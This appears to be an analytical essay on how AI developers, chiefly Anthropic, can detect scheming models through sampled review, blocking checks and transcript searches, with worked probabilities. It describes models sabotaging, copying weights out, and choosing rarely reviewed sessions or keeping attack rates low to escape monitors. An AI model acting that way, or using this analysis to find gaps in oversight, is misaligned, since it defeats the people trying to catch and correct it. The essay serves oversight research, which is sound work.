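Every stage can miss real cases, so overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls. Anthropic tested its second stage by adding to a day's traffic five transcripts from an exercise in which people had acted out attacks. The stage caught four, a recall of 80%. If the first stage has the same recall, overall recall is 64%, and reviewing 5% of sessions gives a d of 3.2%. But with only five transcripts, the second stage's true recall could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

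According to Mowshowitz, by August the second stage was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the real alarms. If it loses half the real alarms in the example, d falls to 2%, and the developer needs 149 attempts instead of 74 for a 95% chance of catching one. Such a filter may still be worth having, because a researcher who has to read 5,000 flags a day will also miss real alarms.

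### Reviewing the most powerful sessions first

Auditors and inspectors rarely check all items at the same rate. Financial auditors often choose invoices with a probability proportional to their value, because an error in a large invoice does more damage. An invoice for £100,000 is then 100 times as likely to be checked as one for £1,000, and the auditors check every invoice above a certain size.

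Nuclear inspectors also choose how many items to check based on how many a thief would have to take. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with one kilogram in each. A thief has to empty eight, so inspectors who check about 310 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty container. If each container holds eight kilograms, the thief needs only one, and the inspectors have to check 950 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well against harm that takes many acts, but when one act is enough, it requires checking almost everything.

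An AI developer can apply both ideas. Suppose that 10,000 of its 10 million daily sessions have high permissions, and that it can review 5% of all sessions, or 500,000 a day. Reviewing every high-permission session uses 2% of that capacity and leaves enough to review 4.9% of the other sessions. The table compares four plans, all with a recall of 80%.

| Plan | Reviews a day | Chance of catching at least one of ten attempts in powerful sessions | The same for ten attempts in other sessions |
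|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of everything | 500,000 | 34% | 34% |
| All powerful sessions, 4.9% of the others | 500,000 | over 99.99% | 33% |
| 25% of powerful sessions, 0.2% of the others | about 22,500 | 89% | 2% |
| All powerful sessions, none of the others | 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0% |

The second plan is better than uniform sampling almost regardless of where the attempts occur. It gives up one percentage point in ordinary sessions and gains about 66 points in powerful ones. It also works if the developer often misjudges which sessions are powerful. If nine of the ten attempts occur in sessions the developer wrongly considered harmless, the developer still has an 86% chance of catching at least one, mostly because of the single attempt in a correctly classified session.

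The third plan is roughly what Anthropic does with its common coding agents and other tool-using traffic, although it sorts traffic partly by type of software and samples actions instead of sessions. The plan requires little reviewing but depends much more on sorting the sessions correctly. If nine of the ten attempts are in sessions with a 0.2% review rate, the chance of catching any of the ten is about 21%.

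Under the last plan, a model that worked out which sessions nobody reviews could scheme there with no risk of exposure. Mowshowitz argues that every output should have some small random chance of review, even where the developer can't think of anything that might go wrong. Mowshowitz would also have monitors flag anything they don't understand, not only things that look clearly wrong. Otherwise, an odd event that fits no known kind of misconduct might never reach a person.

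Some random review is worth having, but a very small amount does little against rare attempts. If the developer reviews 0.02% of ordinary sessions, nearly 19,000 attempts must occur in ordinary sessions before it has a 95% chance of catching one. The random sample does give a fair estimate of how common misbehaviour is in sessions the developer thought harmless, which a targeted sample can't do because it leaves those sessions out. At 10 million sessions a day, a 0.02% sample is 2,000 sessions, enough to reveal within a few days an overlooked type of misconduct that occurs once in 1,000 sessions.

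### Stopping an act instead of finding it later

Review after the fact can't prevent a first success that is irreversible, but a blocking safeguard can.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts, and each would succeed 10% of the time if nothing stopped it. The next table gives the chance that at least one succeeds. Where the developer investigates, assume that it finds out before the next attempt and stops all further ones.

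| Safeguard, with a recall of 80% | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Review of 5% of sessions afterwards | 56% |
| Review of every session afterwards | 12% |
| Blocking check on every attempt, but nobody investigates | 18% |
| Blocking check on every attempt, and the developer investigates the first block | 2% |

Reviewing 5% of sessions barely changes the result. Reviewing every session after it ends helps a great deal, because most attempts fail and the developer usually discovers a failed attempt before another succeeds. Most of the remaining 12% risk comes from the 10% chance that the first attempt succeeds, which later review can't undo.

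A developer that automatically blocks suspicious actions but lets the model carry on loses much of the benefit of blocking. The check stops four attempts in five, but the model can keep trying. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises from 18% over ten attempts to 87% over 100. If the developer instead investigates the first block and then withdraws the model, the chance stays at 2%, however many attempts the model would have made.

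Blocking interrupts honest work. If a check stopped 1% of sessions, the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitor flagged, it would interrupt 100,000 sessions a day in the example. If the developer applied it only to the 10,000 powerful sessions, it would interrupt about 100 a day, few enough for people to examine each one. Applying the check to a random 5% of actions would make little sense, since 95% of harmful acts would go unchecked.

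Anthropic already has a model review changes to its code before they take effect. In August, Claude Opus 4.8 did this work, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review. Anthropic said in April that it had not designed its blocking measures specifically for the ways its models might do serious harm, though it thought they made some of those ways harder. Some of these measures are ordinary security controls that would exist anyway. Their value against a scheming model is a side effect, and it is hard to estimate what share of such a model's attempts they would catch.

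### Whether a model that attacks once will attack again

A small d is much less worrying if a model that attacks at all will attack many times. Anthropic's April argument that such a model would do so assumes that it decides independently at each good opportunity.

Suppose there are n opportunities and the model attacks at each with probability p. There are n ways to attack exactly once, and each requires one attack and n − 1 refusals, so the chance of exactly one attack is

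n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

This is highest when p is 1/n, where it equals

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

With three opportunities that is 44%, with ten it is 39%, and as n grows it falls towards 37%. So whatever rate the model chooses, the chance that it either never attacks or attacks at least twice is at least 56% with three opportunities and approaches a minimum of 63% with many. (Anthropic's footnote leaves out a "1 −" and gives the formula for exactly one attack as though it were the chance of the alternative, but its percentages are correct.)

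That 63% includes the cases in which nothing happens, whereas a developer that relies on repetition needs to know how likely a second attack is *given* a first. If λ is the expected number of attacks and there are many opportunities, that chance is

1 − λ / (e^λ − 1)

It exceeds 50% only when λ is more than about 1.26.

| Expected attacks (λ) | Chance of a second attack, given a first | Chance of catching at least one, if d is 4% | Chance of catching at least one, if d is 80% |
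|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 81% |
| 1 | 42% | 6% | 87% |
| 1.26 | 50% | 7% | 89% |
| 3 | 84% | 12% | 96% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 98% | almost 100% |

The last two columns also assume that the model attacks at least once. They suggest that a second attack matters less than the argument implies. If d is 80%, the developer will probably catch a single attack. If d is 4%, a second attack raises the chance of a catch only to about 8%, and the developer would need dozens of attacks for a high chance. Repeated attacks help the developer most when d is between these values. For example, if the developer reviews 25% of the relevant sessions with a recall of 80%, d is 20%, and the chance of a catch is about 21% when λ is 0.1 and 86% when λ is 10.

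Anthropic makes a better argument when it says that a model is unlikely to tune its rate of attack perfectly. Suppose λ is unknown and could be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If the model attacks once, the chance of a second attack is then 87%, because most values of λ that would produce any attacks would produce several. The chance of catching at least one attack, given that the model makes any, is 57% if d is 4% and 97% if d is 80%. So it is reasonable to expect repeated attacks from a model whose rate is unknown, unless there is reason to think it deliberately keeps that rate low.

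Anthropic's assumption of independence is also partly right. An instance ordinarily doesn't know what the others have done, so it can't hold back because another has already attacked. A very selective schemer also can't easily ensure that exactly one attack happens. If every instance waits for an opportunity so good that only one comes up on average across all instances, there will sometimes be none and sometimes three. A schemer that also mistakes ordinary sessions for opportunities will make extra, futile attempts that the developer may catch.

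But the number of attempts can be very low if the model acts only when it is nearly sure to succeed. Mowshowitz expects that models able to understand the consequences of getting caught will, like people with one chance at something, often wait until they are about to lose the option of waiting or have overwhelming evidence that they will succeed. Such a model might go a long time without an attempt, so past monitoring would reveal little about how it would behave when a good enough chance appeared. Anthropic made an exception for attacks in which the first success changes the model's weights or instructions in a way that discourages later attacks. An attack that achieves all of the model's goals could have the same effect without changing its weights or instructions.

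### The four links of Claim 5.1

In August, Anthropic made repeated attempts the first step of a longer argument, which it called Claim 5.1. The claim is that the company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from reversible threats that arise in its internal use of the models, if the misalignment is already known or confined to particular contexts. It leaves out widespread underperformance on safety research, which has a claim of its own. The argument has four links:

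1. A model that attempts such harm will probably do so several times.
2. Many of those attempts will occur where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Anthropic will probably detect at least one of them.
4. Once it has detected one, Anthropic will probably be able to mitigate the harm.

The restriction to reversible threats is sensible. If Anthropic can undo the damage, it can tolerate missing several attempts as long as it catches one soon enough, and sampling is best at catching one of several. But all four links have to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding when the ones before it hold, the whole chain has a 66% chance. For the chain to reach 95%, each link needs nearly 99%.

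METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's agreement is some evidence of low risk, but it does not independently verify the monitoring figures, because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's own report.

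The second link is weakest when the attempts have a common cause. Suppose Anthropic monitors 90% of its powerful sessions. If ten attempts are scattered at random, the chance that monitoring misses all of them is one in ten billion. If they all come from one unusual set-up, the chance is 10%. The set-up that weakens the second link could also strengthen the first, because a model that attacks in it once may attack in it every day. Strong evidence for the first link is therefore not strong evidence for the second.

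Anthropic has publicly acknowledged limits to this link. In a securities filing of 26 October, it warned that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misconduct (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*). Companies list risks generously in such filings, so the warning does not show that coverage is poor. The August report contained a more specific concern. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepted that its models might understand how it oversees them better than its researchers believe. If they do, they could choose to misbehave in sessions with little monitoring, and the average coverage would overstate the chance of catching them.

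Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage would stand out from the misbehaviour Anthropic already tolerates. His doubt mainly concerns the third link, detection. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of sabotage attempts, but the flags look so much like ordinary rule-breaking that staff investigate only one in ten. The effective d is then 8%, and the chance of recognising at least one of ten attempts falls from over 99.99% to 57%.

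This is a strong objection to the words "at least one". Anthropic's recall figures measure whether a monitor flags a bad transcript, so a transcript that is flagged and then tolerated still counts as a success. The objection is weaker for blatant acts, because few people would confuse an agent copying model weights to an outside server with one taking a shortcut in a coding task.

The fourth link has received less attention, although Anthropic discussed it frankly in its April assessment. When staff discover strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal messaging system and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic had not evaluated how well such investigations work. It expected them to catch blatant misalignment, but said they might not reliably catch subtler forms where the evidence is ambiguous.

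Anthropic also said it was less likely to investigate failures that were rarer and had no clear path to a major incident. That is a sensible way to divide limited time among ordinary faults, but a poor rule for sabotage under light sampling, because acts that are rarely detected may not be rare. If d is 4%, the developer catches about one attempt in 25. After catching one, it should assume, until it has looked, that its records contain around two dozen others.

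A developer that has kept its transcripts can search all of them for rare attempts instead of relying on a sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 481 million transcripts after break-ins by its models. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and the full search found all four known incidents again.

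Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a search with a recall of only 47% would find all four about one time in 20. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like. The first scan might have missed a different kind of incident, with no web address in the transcript.
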